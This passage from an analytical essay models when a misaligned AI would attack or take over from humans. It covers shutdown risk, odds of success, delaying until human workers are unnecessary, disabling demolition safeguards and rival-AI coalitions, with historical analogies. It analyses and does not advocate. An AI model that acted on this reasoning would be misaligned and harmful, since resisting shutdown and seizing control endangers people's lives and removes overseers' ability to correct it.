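In the earlier examples, people's old standard of living was protected only if the AI would lose more than 5% from an attack. Destroying half of the AI's capital would be more than enough if δ is 0.9, but destroying even nine tenths of it wouldn't be enough if δ is 0.99.

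An AI whose goals concern the very long run might be very patient. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. If an AI wanted only to fill as much of space as possible and nothing else threatened its plans, a delay of a few years would barely reduce how much it could fill. Nobody knows whether AIs will have such goals. An AI that wants a high score on its current task might consider a year's delay disastrous.

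An AI competing with a rival can't regain its relative position just by waiting. Suppose two AIs are equally large and both double their capital every year. If one fights humans and loses half its capital, it holds a third of the combined total, and it will still hold a third in a hundred years if both keep growing at the same rate. If it loses 90%, it holds one eleventh. The delay is no longer than it would be without a rival, but the rival gets ahead during it.

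The calculation so far treats all capital as interchangeable. But a war that destroyed half of everything might destroy every plant that makes one essential part. Growth would then stop until the AI had rebuilt one, and the surviving capital might stand idle. The delay is therefore at least as long as it takes to replace whichever essential plant is slowest to rebuild. This is why it matters how concentrated production is, and why an AI preparing for war would want to duplicate its rarest machines first.

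Without such bottlenecks, fighting would destroy a fixed amount of capital, which quickly matters less as the AI grows. Suppose the AI's capital doubles every year, human weapons stay the same, and humans could destroy half of the capital this year. Next year they could destroy a quarter, which would delay the AI by five months, and the year after that an eighth, which would delay it by little more than two months. An AI that could count on growing undisturbed would therefore have good reason to wait.

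### How quickly bombed economies recovered

Human economies have often recovered from bombing faster than people at the time expected. John Stuart Mill explained why in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). People use up and replace most of their wealth every few years anyway, so survivors who still have their land and skills soon rebuild what an enemy has burned. Mill thought a quick recovery depended mainly on whether the population survived.

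Later evidence largely supports him. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which destroyed almost half of the buildings in the 66 targeted cities. Most of these cities regained their former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. In a 2011 study of Vietnam, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found that the districts the United States had bombed most heavily were no poorer in 2002 than the others.

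An AI would keep its skills even more completely than a bombed city does, because its weights would survive. But it could do nothing without chips, whereas people who have lost everything can still clear rubble with their hands. The AI's nearest equivalent to Mill's surviving population would be the chips and robots that still worked. To rebuild, it would need at least a small set of machines that could build all the others.

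The bombing of Germany shows what can make damage last. American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943 because many weapons needed bearings and few towns made them. Output there fell sharply, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the results in 1945, found no measurable effect on essential war production. Manufacturers had drawn on stocks, redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings, and moved production elsewhere. By contrast, after attacks on synthetic fuel plants began in May 1944, monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 by September, according to the same survey. Fuel was harder to replace, and the bombers kept coming back before repair crews had finished.

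Bahrain's data centers were also attacked repeatedly. A single attack would set the AI back only until it rebuilt, but continued attacks could keep it from rebuilding at all. Humans could do this only if they were able to keep fighting, and a dominant AI would try to stop them.

### Would expensive factories keep the peace?

Cheap machine labor might make war more damaging economically. Today, much of what makes a country productive is its workers' knowledge, which survives the loss of a factory. If machines did all the work, bombs could destroy nearly all of a country's productive capacity. The argument is that capital would then be expensive compared with labor, so a counterattack on factories would be extremely damaging, and even a strong AI should hesitate to provoke one.

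This argument is right about what an AI has to lose, but capital that is expensive compared with labor may still be quick to rebuild. Factories could become expensive compared with labor because labor has become nearly free. If robots can build a new plant in months, losing the old one causes only a short delay. The argument is stronger for an AI whose growth has slowed. If its capital doubled only every 20 years, losing half would set it back 20 years. Even at δ = 0.99, that delay is a loss of up to 18%, compared with 5% in the earlier examples.

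What limits the AI's growth also matters. If it is short of land, energy and ore rather than equipment, the things it most wants from humans are also the hardest to destroy. People could burn a solar farm, for example, but the AI could still use the sunlight that falls on the land. In the example at the start of this section, *h* could then never come close to 1, however hard people tried to leave nothing behind.

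An attacker can also leave the machines intact and target the people who run them, or those people's control over them. In the bargaining model, this lowers *d* even when factories are expensive. Such an attack could still be terrible for humans, but damage deters an AI only if it affects things the AI wants. Human deaths would not deter it unless it cares about people or has some use for them.

Defenders can respond to this by destroying what they are about to lose. When German troops entered the naval base at Toulon in November 1942 to seize the French fleet, the crews sank most of it first. In early 1991, Iraqi forces retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and firefighters did not put out the last of them until November. In their 2021 article *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued that Taiwan should threaten in peacetime to destroy TSMC's chip plants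 if China invaded, so that China would have less to gain.

The threat deters an AI only if people would have enough warning, could still reach the equipment, and would go through with it. The crews at Toulon had prepared long in advance and needed only a few hours. People whose power stations and factories already ran on AI systems might find that their commands no longer worked. An AI could also take control gradually, without any moment that clearly called for demolition.

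The main obstacle to destroying what the AI needs may be that people are unwilling to do it. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, bridges and power plants. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials and factory managers obstructed the order because Germans would need those things after the war. People facing an AI would have the same reason to hold back if they expected to survive, since wrecking the power grid and the water supply would hurt them first. If they expected to die, they would have little to lose by destroying everything.

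The owners' threat to destroy their mines and power stations is therefore more believable as a response to extermination than to theft. If an AI offered them a comfortable life in return for handing these over undamaged, they would have a strong reason to accept. The threat might then save people's lives without saving much of their property or freedom.

People could try to make the threat more believable by building systems that destroy the equipment automatically. No one would then have to decide at the last moment, but a false alarm could wreck a power grid in peacetime. An AI that knew about such a system would also have a reason to disable it first.

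## How much does the risk of defeat or sabotage deter an AI?

An AI can rebuild a bombed factory, but if it loses a war, humans might delete every copy of it. Attacking is therefore a gamble, and its appeal depends on what the AI would have if it kept the peace. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down next week might accept a 50% chance of winning, but the same chance would be a terrible bet for an AI that was already getting most of what it wanted and expected that to continue.

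Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, concluded that an AI that is less likely to win also has less reason to fight. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the idea in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He argues that an AI's decision depends on its chance of success, what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option. In his view, the classic warnings about AI takeover could leave out most of these factors because they were about an AI that could win easily in many different ways, so even a slight benefit would be reason enough to take over. If an AI might lose, showing that power would be useful to it isn't enough to show that it would try to take over.

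### What peace is worth to an AI that humans can shut down

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, turns this choice into a calculation. Time passes in steps. An AI at peace gets a reward *r* at every step until humans shut it down, and the chance that they do so is *h* at each step. The AI gives the next step's reward a weight of β compared with this step's. (This is the same idea as δ, but per step instead of per year.) Since the AI must also survive to collect the next reward, peace is worth

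*r* + β(1−*h*)*r* + β²(1−*h*)²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − β(1−*h*)).

Alternatively, the AI can seize control for good. It then pays a one-time cost *C* and misses one step's reward, but afterwards it gets *r* at every step with no risk of a shutdown. This is worth

β*r* / (1−β) − *C*.

If β is 0.99 and *h* is 1%, peace is worth about 50*r* and secure control is worth 99*r* before subtracting *C*. The AI therefore attacks if *C* is below about 49*r*, or 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI has less to gain. With β at 0.9 and *h* at 10%, it attacks only if *C* is below about 3.7*r*. With β at 0.5, it doesn't attack even if *C* is zero and humans have a 50% chance of shutting it down at every step.

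A step could be a day or a year, and nobody knows the right values for real AIs. The figures illustrate how the AI's choice changes when one of the quantities changes.

### What if the attack might fail?

Saklakov assumes that every attack succeeds. The extension below, which is not in his paper, drops that assumption. Let *q* be the chance that the attack succeeds, suppose that the AI gets nothing if it fails, and set *C* to zero. The AI then attacks if

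*q* · β*r* / (1−β) > *r* / (1 − β(1−*h*)).

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of peace if β = 0.99 | Chance of success needed if β = 0.99 | Chance of success needed if β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100*r* | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 92% | 50% |
| 1% | 50*r* | 51% | 9% |
| 5% | 17*r* | 17% | 2% |

When *h* is zero, the AI never attacks, because it already has everything it would get by winning. When *h* is 5%, it expects so little from peace that it would attack even with a five-in-six chance of losing. The risk of defeat deters an AI more when peace is safer and more rewarding.

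An AI's patience is a disadvantage for humans here, as it was with destroyed factories. A patient AI cares a great deal about rewards in the distant future, and even a small chance of shutdown at each step makes it unlikely to survive long enough to receive them.

Even if humans can't make an AI less likely to win, they can still make peace safer for it. Reducing *h* from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of success that the AI needs for conflict to be worthwhile from 51% to 92%, without changing either side's strength. Barnett's proposal to give AIs legal rights relies on much the same reasoning. But people want to be able to shut an AI down because it might turn out to be dangerous. If they give up that power and the AI keeps getting stronger, *q* may eventually rise above 92% anyway.

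### How much more could the AI gain by winning?

In these calculations, the AI gets the same reward after conquest as before, so it gains only safety. If conquest multiplied its reward by ten, an AI that was perfectly safe at peace would attack with more than about a 10% chance of success. If it multiplied the reward by a thousand, a chance of about 0.1% would be enough.

How much the reward rises depends on the AI's goals as well as on what it seizes. With a thousand times the resources, an AI with an insatiable goal might get a thousand times as much of what it wants, while one that is easy to satisfy might gain almost nothing. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, compares these two kinds of AI. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep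 the peace, and it might not believe the offer.

The proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs* is to train AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In the main example, an AI's payoff from a wealth of *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which is close to its maximum of 1 after a few hundred dollars. The AI again has a 50% chance of taking over. It thinks humans are only 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it, and it would get nothing if they broke the promise. It still prefers peace if

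0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*w*)) > 0.5,

and an offer of $394 is enough to satisfy this. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day.

By the same reasoning, even a very small risk of defeat can protect people. In an earlier example, an AI that was easy to satisfy lost only about 0.003% of its payoff by leaving humans 5% of all resources. If peace were otherwise safe, a 1 in 34,000 chance of losing everything in a conflict would be enough to make it leave them that share. An AI whose payoff rose in proportion to its resources would do so only if the chance of defeat were more than 5%.

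A chance of total defeat is a scaling cost, so it matters less only if defeat becomes less likely. Defeat probably will become less likely as an AI gets stronger, but the AI may still find it hard to be sure of winning, because it can't rehearse a war against all of humanity and might not know about every weapon or safeguard it would face. A remaining 0.1% chance of defeat would barely deter an AI with an insatiable goal, but it could strongly deter one that is easy to satisfy.

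However, an AI that needs very little also cares most about not losing it, so if it thinks it is 99% likely to win and humans are only 95% likely to keep paying, no payment will make peace the better choice. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that small payments wouldn't restrain extremely powerful AIs that were nearly certain of success. Extreme caution can also encourage smaller crimes. An AI that cared about little beyond its first few dollars would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of being paid $394. Such caution therefore protects people's lives and freedom from a risky takeover, but not their property from theft that is nearly certain to succeed.

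Only some current AIs are cautious about risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens in a game and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, which is cautious, while GPT-5.6 treated it as worth about 9.5, which the researchers count as neutral. Other recent models were also close to neutral, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 much more so, with very high rates of refusal. So models don't necessarily become neutral about risk as they become more capable.

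These results don't show how a model would weigh a chance to take over the world. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what AIs do as agents, and they tested only even odds. An AI could also be nearly neutral about small sums and very cautious about large ones. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. In the takeover example, an offer of about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, would still be enough to buy it off.

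### Threats that deter and threats that provoke

The power to shut an AI down can deter an attack or provoke one, depending on when humans use it. If they use it only against an AI that attacks, it lowers *q* without changing *h*. But if they might also use it against an AI that has done nothing wrong, it raises *h* and makes peace less attractive to the AI.

Thompson first considers an AI that is weak enough for humans to punish and that can either buy zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps with a fine or a limit on its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, worse if it buys, and worst if it steals and humans punish it. It will therefore buy if it expects punishment. But humans will punish it only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. They would probably fight back against an attempt to kill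 them, but a war over one stolen mine might not be worth it. An AI that took property in small enough amounts might never provoke a response.

Human fear can lead an AI to attack when it otherwise would not. Suppose that *h* is 0.1% and the AI has a 70% chance of winning, which is less than the 92% it needs. If humans learn of the 70%, become nervous and raise *h* to 1%, the AI needs only 51%, so it attacks. Saklakov reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, and both sides know it, humans will try to shut it down first, so no peace is stable. Peace can last only if fighting would leave the AI worse off and humans know this.

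He expects most AIs that don't share human values to fail this test. He relies mainly on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which he takes to show that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that neither this theorem nor others like it show that AIs would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Conquest also isn't the only way to avoid shutdown. A guarantee that the AI trusted would lower *h* too, without the risk of losing a war.

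States might also threaten one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state's project seemed likely to give it dominance, or to escape its control, rivals would disable the project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centers as a last resort. The three think a project would be hard to protect from these attacks. Building a huge data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

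This threat is aimed at governments and companies, and its main benefit for humans might be to stop any AI from becoming dominant. It could also give an AI that wanted to survive a reason to avoid looking like a bid for dominance. But if states attacked every project that seemed too powerful, they would raise *h* for well-behaved AIs too. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on inspections and to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, which would help keep the threat conditional.

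The standoff would probably weaken as AI improved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. An AI that was good at finding and fixing flaws in its own software could bring this about. Rivals would then have to choose between starting a war and accepting the AI's growth.

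### Sabotage during and after a takeover

Human conquerors have relied on people who might turn against them. In 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment at the Vemork plant, which supplied Germany's nuclear research, using plans from engineers who had worked there. In 1944, French railway workers helped delay German trains on their way to Normandy. They could do so much damage because the occupiers needed them to run the trains.

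An AI with labor independence would no longer give human workers access to its machines, so humans would lose their best opportunities for sabotage along with the value of their labor. An AI that seized power earlier, as Cotra thinks is plausible, would still have people in some key jobs. It would have to watch them closely, and it couldn't replace them all if they rebelled. This is a reason for an AI to delay a takeover until it no longer needs them.

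People outside the AI's factories could keep fighting after it had won. Saklakov assumes that a victorious AI is safe forever. Under that assumption, with β at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step at peace, the AI would need a 51% chance of winning to attack. If the resistance still had a 0.5% chance of destroying the AI at each step after conquest, the AI would need a 76% chance. If conquest didn't reduce the danger at all, the AI wouldn't attack even if it were certain to win.

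Resistance that doesn't threaten the AI's survival deters it less. If saboteurs destroyed a tenth of its output at every step, the AI would need a 56% chance of winning for conflict to be worthwhile, instead of 51%. Small groups with improvised weapons might struggle to destroy even that much, especially if the AI's output grew and theirs didn't.

Strong armies have often defeated a government quickly and then struggled to control the country. Soviet troops took Kabul within days in December 1979, fought guerrillas for nine years, and left in 1989. The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers there, and its enemies received weapons from abroad. An AI fighting with robots would lose only equipment, however, and after a worldwide conquest human resisters might have no outside supplier. The AI could also search for them with far more surveillance than any human army has had.

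The AI might also kill everyone, since it would have no use for them as workers. The prospect of endless resistance could therefore deter it from occupying people's land while making extermination look better than occupation. That prospect protects people's property and freedom only if something else, such as the damage desperate people would do or the other remaining costs of conflict, also makes killing them a bad choice.

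### Would the AI's own agents obey it?

An AI at war might also face sabotage from AIs it had created to fight for it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), argues that this danger could stop an AI from trying to seize power. Gans imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips, in a world where the stronger can take everything from the weaker. To become stronger, the AI would have to switch on a second AI that specialized in gaining power. That second AI would be stronger than the first and have a different goal, so it could take all of the first AI's resources. A paperclip AI that understood this would not switch it on.

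Gans argues that an AI would have the same problem controlling its agents that humans have controlling AI. He thinks it could still switch on AIs that specialized in research, because they wouldn't gather power and it could withhold resources from them. On these assumptions, the paperclip AI would stay weak and get its materials by trade.

The argument assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist of this kind. Gans discusses two ways it could fail. First, the AI might be better than humans at giving its agents the right goals. For example, it could build an agent that wanted only to hand over resources for making paperclips. Gans replies that such an agent might never be sure its work was finished, so it might refuse to switch itself off and keep gathering power. Second, the AI might be able to improve itself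 while keeping its original goal, in which case it wouldn't need a separate agent. Gans leaves open whether this is possible. Thompson assumes his AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates.

Copies of the AI would be the obvious agents to use, but whether it could trust them depends on the kind of goal they had. If they all wanted the world to contain more paperclips, it wouldn't matter which of them held power, but they would be rivals if each wanted a high score for itself. *Risk-Averse AIs* raises the same question about payments, because copies of an AI might care about one another's money as much as their own, or not at all.

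Gans's conclusion that the AI will never try is probably too strong, because his specialist cares only about power. In a milder version of his argument, the risk of disloyal agents just lowers the AI's chance of success in the gamble. If an AI had a 90% chance of defeating humans but thought its agents were only 60% likely to stay loyal afterwards, its overall chance of success would be 54%. This protection may weaken if researchers learn how to make AIs reliably pursue the goals they are given, because an AI could use the same methods on its own agents.

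### Attacking now or waiting

In Saklakov's model, an AI attacks at once or never, because its prospects don't change. He notes that waiting could make sense if the AI would lose less by attacking later or be more likely to succeed. A growing AI would usually meet that condition.

Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning today, with β at 0.99 and *h* at 1%. An attack now is worth about 59*r*, compared with 50*r* for permanent peace. If the AI's chance of winning would rise to 90% after 10 steps, waiting until then is worth 82*r*, including what it earns in the meantime. Waiting is worth about 64*r* if the rise would take 50 steps, and only 55*r* if it would take 100, because humans would probably have shut the AI down by then. In the last case, the AI would do better to attack now.

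The risk of shutdown, *h*, mostly determines how fast an AI's chance of winning must rise for waiting to be worthwhile. If *h* is 1%, an AI with a 90% chance of winning gains by waiting one more step if its chance rises by at least 0.8 percentage points. If *h* is 5%, its chance must rise by at least 4.6 points. A high risk of shutdown therefore makes an AI attack sooner and with worse odds, which might give humans a better chance of defeating it.

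While an AI waits, humans might shut it down or build a stronger rival, and companies already replace their leading models within months. An AI with a temporary lead might therefore see today's 60% chance as the best it will ever have. Being replaced would matter much less to an AI whose successor had the same goals.

Waiting keeps the peace only temporarily, because the AI's chance of winning, *q*, can't rise above 100%. An AI that is waiting for better odds becomes most dangerous when its advantage stops growing, since waiting then brings risk without improving its chances. Humans can use the time before that to offer AIs a deal. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AIs that are still unsure of winning to reveal any goals their developers didn't intend and to help make later AIs safe. The offer has to come early, while a failed attack is still likely enough to worry them.

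## Would rival AIs or human coalitions resist an attack?

An AI that could beat humans fighting alone might still lose if others came to their defense. Human weapons threaten an AI less as it grows, but a rival AI can grow just as fast, so its resistance could still cause the attacker serious losses, however rich the attacker becomes.

When one AI attacks humans, a rival AI can defend them, strike the attacker once the war has weakened it, or join the attack and share the gains.

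A rival AI that cares nothing about humans can still benefit from defending them, because whatever the attacker seizes makes it more dangerous to the rival. Suppose the rival expects to lose 20% of its resources later if the attack succeeds, and its help would cut the chance of success from 90% to 40%. Helping then saves the rival an expected 10% of its resources, so it will help if fighting would use up less than that. Most of the costs of conflict discussed so far protect human lives better than human property, but the threat of a rival's resistance may protect property better, because the rival cares who ends up with the mines and power stations and may not mind what happens to their owners.

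A rival benefits from striking the attacker if the war has destroyed much of the attacker's equipment or drawn its forces away from home. The best time to strike may come late in the war, too late to save anyone. But an attacker that feared such a strike would have to keep some of its forces back, and might decide not to attack at all.

A rival AI would gain from joining the attack if its share of the spoils is worth more than what it loses in the fighting, and if the attacker won't turn on it afterwards. The attacker could also offer the rival resources to stay out, which might mean giving up less than it would in a deal with humans.

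### Two AIs and a weaker third party

Suppose one AI has a strength of 45, another has 40, and humans have 15. Any side with more than half of the total strength wins, and allies divide what they take in proportion to their strength. Suppose also, for now, that fighting destroys nothing.

| What happens | Leading AI | Second AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Both AIs attack humans | 53 | 47 | 0 |
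| Leading AI and humans attack the second AI | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Second AI and humans attack the leading AI | 0 | 73 | 27 |

Any two parties can beat the third, so both AIs have a use for human allies. The second AI also has a good reason not to join an attack on humans. Unless it got at least 10 of the humans' 15 units, the leading AI would have more than half of the total and could take the rest. If the second AI got more than 10, the leading AI would be in danger.

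Humans gain less if their side wins a war, because their ally would then hold about three quarters of everything and could turn on them. They do best if the alliance prevents the war.

Dylan Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, does a similar calculation for states with strengths of 9, 6 and 3. The weakest ends up with 6 if it helps the middle state defeat the strongest, but only 5 if it helps the strongest defeat the middle one. He concludes that the two weaker states will usually ally. He also discusses an argument by R. Harrison Wagner that three roughly equal states should be safe from one another. If one conquered another, the third would face an enemy twice its size, so it would always help the victim.

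Still, no division of the total is stable in this game. At least one party always has something, and the other two would gain by taking and splitting it. If the AIs agree to split the human share, humans can offer the second AI a larger share to help them fight the leader. The leader can then offer humans more than the second AI does for their help, and so on.

The damage from fighting can interrupt this cycle, sometimes protecting the weakest party. If every war destroyed 20 units, the AIs would lose by attacking humans, who have only 15, while an attack on either AI could still yield a net gain. But a war against humans would probably do less damage than a war between AIs, so this protection may be small.

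Human help decides the outcome only if humans are stronger than the difference in strength between the two AIs. If each AI has a strength of 49 and humans have 2, humans could choose the winner. If the AIs have 80 and 12 and humans have 8, the weaker AI and humans can't stop the leading AI even together, and the weaker AI would be wise to make peace with it or ask for a share of the spoils.

Growth can remove the humans' influence even if the AIs stay evenly matched. Suppose both AIs in the table grow tenfold, to 450 and 400, while human strength stays at 15. The gap between the AIs is then 50, and the leading AI has more than half of the total strength. The human share is also too small for the second AI to be much alarmed if the leading AI captures it. Rival resistance is therefore a scaling cost only for attacks that rivals care about, and they may stop caring about attacks on humans.

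### How often coalitions have stopped a rising power

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that one state can almost never dominate others for long, because the others build up their own forces and ally against it. His main evidence came from Europe. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), attempts by one state to dominate the others have failed there repeatedly for a thousand years.

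*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looks for the same pattern elsewhere, drawing on eight case studies that also appear in *The Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007). The cases include Assyria, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The researchers asked separately whether threatened states resisted and whether the system stayed balanced, because states might resist and still lose.

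One power repeatedly came to dominate. The book's wider survey covers more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press, balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, and Europe was unusual in never having a single dominant power. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also found strong evidence against the idea that balance is normal.

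Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why coalitions fail. Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Some join the conqueror for a share of the spoils. A clever conqueror encourages both by making separate offers. States may also be unsure who the main threat is, or may fear a weaker neighbor more than a stronger state farther away.

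Human governments could easily make the same mistakes if an AI attacked one country at a time. Suppose ten countries remain, and each thinks it has a 30% chance of losing everything if nobody stops the AI. Joining the resistance would cost a country 2% of its wealth and raise the chance of stopping the AI by 5 percentage points. Joining is worth only 1.5% of its wealth to that country (5% of 30%), so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would pay 2% and gain 15%.

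A coalition's success can depend on when it forms and whom it opposes. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* contrasts successful coalitions against the kingdoms of Wei and Qi with the failure to stop Qin, which had conquered all the others by 221 BC. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on a history blog, describes how Rome beat a coalition of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls in the war of 298–290 BC, and then defeated King Pyrrhus, whom the Greek cities of Italy had called in. Once such resistance fails, a state gains more from being on good terms with the leading power than from trying to keep it weak. A rival AI might make the same shift as soon as it concluded that the leading AI could no longer be stopped.

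A rival AI might even join an attack it had opposed. In Motin's three cases, two from China and one from the eastern Mediterranean, the two weaker powers usually allied or at least fought each other less. But he also counts four times when one power began to collapse and the other two rushed to seize its territory. In 263, for example, the Chinese state of Wei attacked Shu. Shu's ally Wu launched diversionary attacks, but after these failed, it tried to occupy eastern Shu before Wei could. Similarly, an AI that had sincerely tried to defend humans could decide to seize their power stations before the attacker did.

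Motin also finds that systems with three great powers were violent. The nine major wars in his three cases broke out about 19 years apart on average, compared with 35 to 39 years in systems with two powers or with more than three. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that humans who relied on two rival AIs for safety might be caught in a war between them.

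Whether others resist a leading power also depends on what it seems to want. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson found that over the last five centuries, European states often allied against the strongest land power but much less often against the leading sea power. They attribute this to sea powers being more interested in markets than in other great powers' territory. An AI that grew mainly through trade and building new factories would give much less warning than one that seized human land, so it might meet little resistance until it was too strong to stop.

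AIs might behave differently from ancient states in at least two ways. First, an AI with labor independence could turn captured land into more power by filling it with its own machines. Empires often struggled to gain power from what they seized because they needed obedient subjects. Kaufman and colleagues expect domination to be easier when a conqueror can make such gains, so this difference favors the attacker. Second, a threatened AI might copy an attacker's better methods much faster than ancient states did, if it could steal them or work them out for itself. Those states often failed to copy a conqueror's methods because powerful people at home opposed the changes. This difference favors the attacker's rivals, and it's hard to say which of the two would matter more.

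A dominant power doesn't always conquer its neighbors. According to Oxford University Press, Chinese rulers mostly left Korea, Vietnam and Japan unconquered, and managed the relationship through ceremonies and exchanges of gifts for tribute. Humans living beside a dominant AI might similarly keep their lives and much of their property while deferring to it on anything important. But imperial China had to worry about overextending itself, and an AI that needs no human workers might have less reason to refrain from conquest.

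### Competing for people who can leave

Rival AIs might also protect people without fighting for them, because people could move their production to whichever AI takes the least, as in Henry Thompson's model.

Each AI is strong enough to take whatever it likes from the people in its own area but can't rob the other AIs. It can steal everything, or it can *skim*, taking only part each year and leaving people enough to make staying worthwhile. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's area. The rival will rob them too, but it might take less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is kinder.

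The AI skims under the same condition that leads a settled autocrat to tax, δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. *S* is still the gain from stealing everything, but *T* is now the yearly gain from skimming, and *s* is what the AI can still get each year after people have left. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson notes that people lose this protection if they can't move, if the AIs collude, or if one AI is far stronger than the rest.

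Labor independence weakens it too. A simple extension, not in Thompson's paper, shows how quickly. Suppose that after people leave, the AI can replace a fraction θ of their output with its own machines, so *s* = θ*S*. The condition becomes

*S* − *T* ≤ δ(1 − θ)*S*.

The left side is the share people keep. If δ is 0.99 and the AI can replace 20% of people's output, they can keep up to about 79%. They can keep only about 10% if it can replace 90%, and nothing if it can replace everything. This limit is almost the same as the one in Mohseni's model, where competing AIs will pay humans no more than 1 − θ.

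Leaving also becomes less of a threat when machines do the work. Workers who emigrate today take their skills with them, but the owner of an automated mine would have to leave it behind. The rival AI might also see no reason to admit people who would take up land and produce nothing it needed, unless they brought something else it wanted.

### What human allies could still offer

Humans might have four things to offer a rival AI besides work.

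Human governments control territory, and one could let a rival AI build data centers and military bases close to the attacker. The rival could try to seize the land instead, but getting permission would let it avoid a second war while it is fighting the attacker. This gives humans leverage only as long as they could make the land hard to seize.

Governments can also use their legal authority to freeze the attacker's bank accounts, cancel its electricity contracts and order companies to stop hosting it. An attacker can't simply capture this authority, because it depends on other people and AIs obeying the law. It would be most useful early on, while the attacker still relied on human-controlled banks and power companies. A self-sufficient AI at open war could ignore a court order unless someone enforced it.

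Human weapons might matter for longer. Nine states have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and even a powerful AI might hesitate to face a rival whose human allies could use them. But the AIs could eventually build better weapons, and owning weapons that can decide a war between AIs also makes humans an early target.

Finally, people may know things about the attacker that a rival AI doesn't. The attacker's developer might have records of its training, logs of its behavior or a copy of its weights, which a rival could run on its own computers to look for weaknesses. This information could be extremely valuable, but people can trade it only once. They'd be in a better position if they supplied it in stages or could keep finding out things the rival couldn't.

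Human territory and legal authority are useful to an AI ally partly because people still own and govern things, so an AI that wanted them might protect some human freedom as well as human lives. An AI that wanted only weapons or records might stop protecting people once it had obtained these.

### Would humans and AIs be on opposite sides?

Matthew Barnett, whose proposal for AI rights came up earlier, doubts that future conflicts will set AIs against humans. He expects AIs to have conflicts among themselves, as people do, with humans divided between the AI camps. He treats a difference in values as a relationship between particular agents, so an AI that shared the North Korean government's goals would be opposed to many other people and AIs, but not to that government. He thinks such differences are common and that wars come mainly from the breakdown of institutions that normally keep the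 peace.

Barnett is probably right that AIs with different goals won't automatically side with one another. They would have no more reason to share resources with one another than with humans. The table above shows why an AI might prefer human allies to a deal with its strongest rival.

Two AIs with no shared values could still agree to divide human territory if both want more land and neither needs human workers. AIs might also be better at making deals with one another than with people, perhaps because they could inspect each other's code. Critics of Barnett have asked whether human groups would act together as a monopoly on human labor or ally separately with different AIs. Once human labor is worthless, a monopoly on it gives humans no leverage, and separate alliances depend on what else humans can offer.

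A mixed alliance can also win without protecting its weaker members' freedom. The Spanish soldiers who captured the Aztec capital in 1521 had many thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities. Tlaxcala's people fared better than the defeated Aztecs and kept some privileges and their own local government, but they still became subjects of the Spanish crown. Barnett could therefore be right about who would fight on which side, even if humans ended up with little power on any side.

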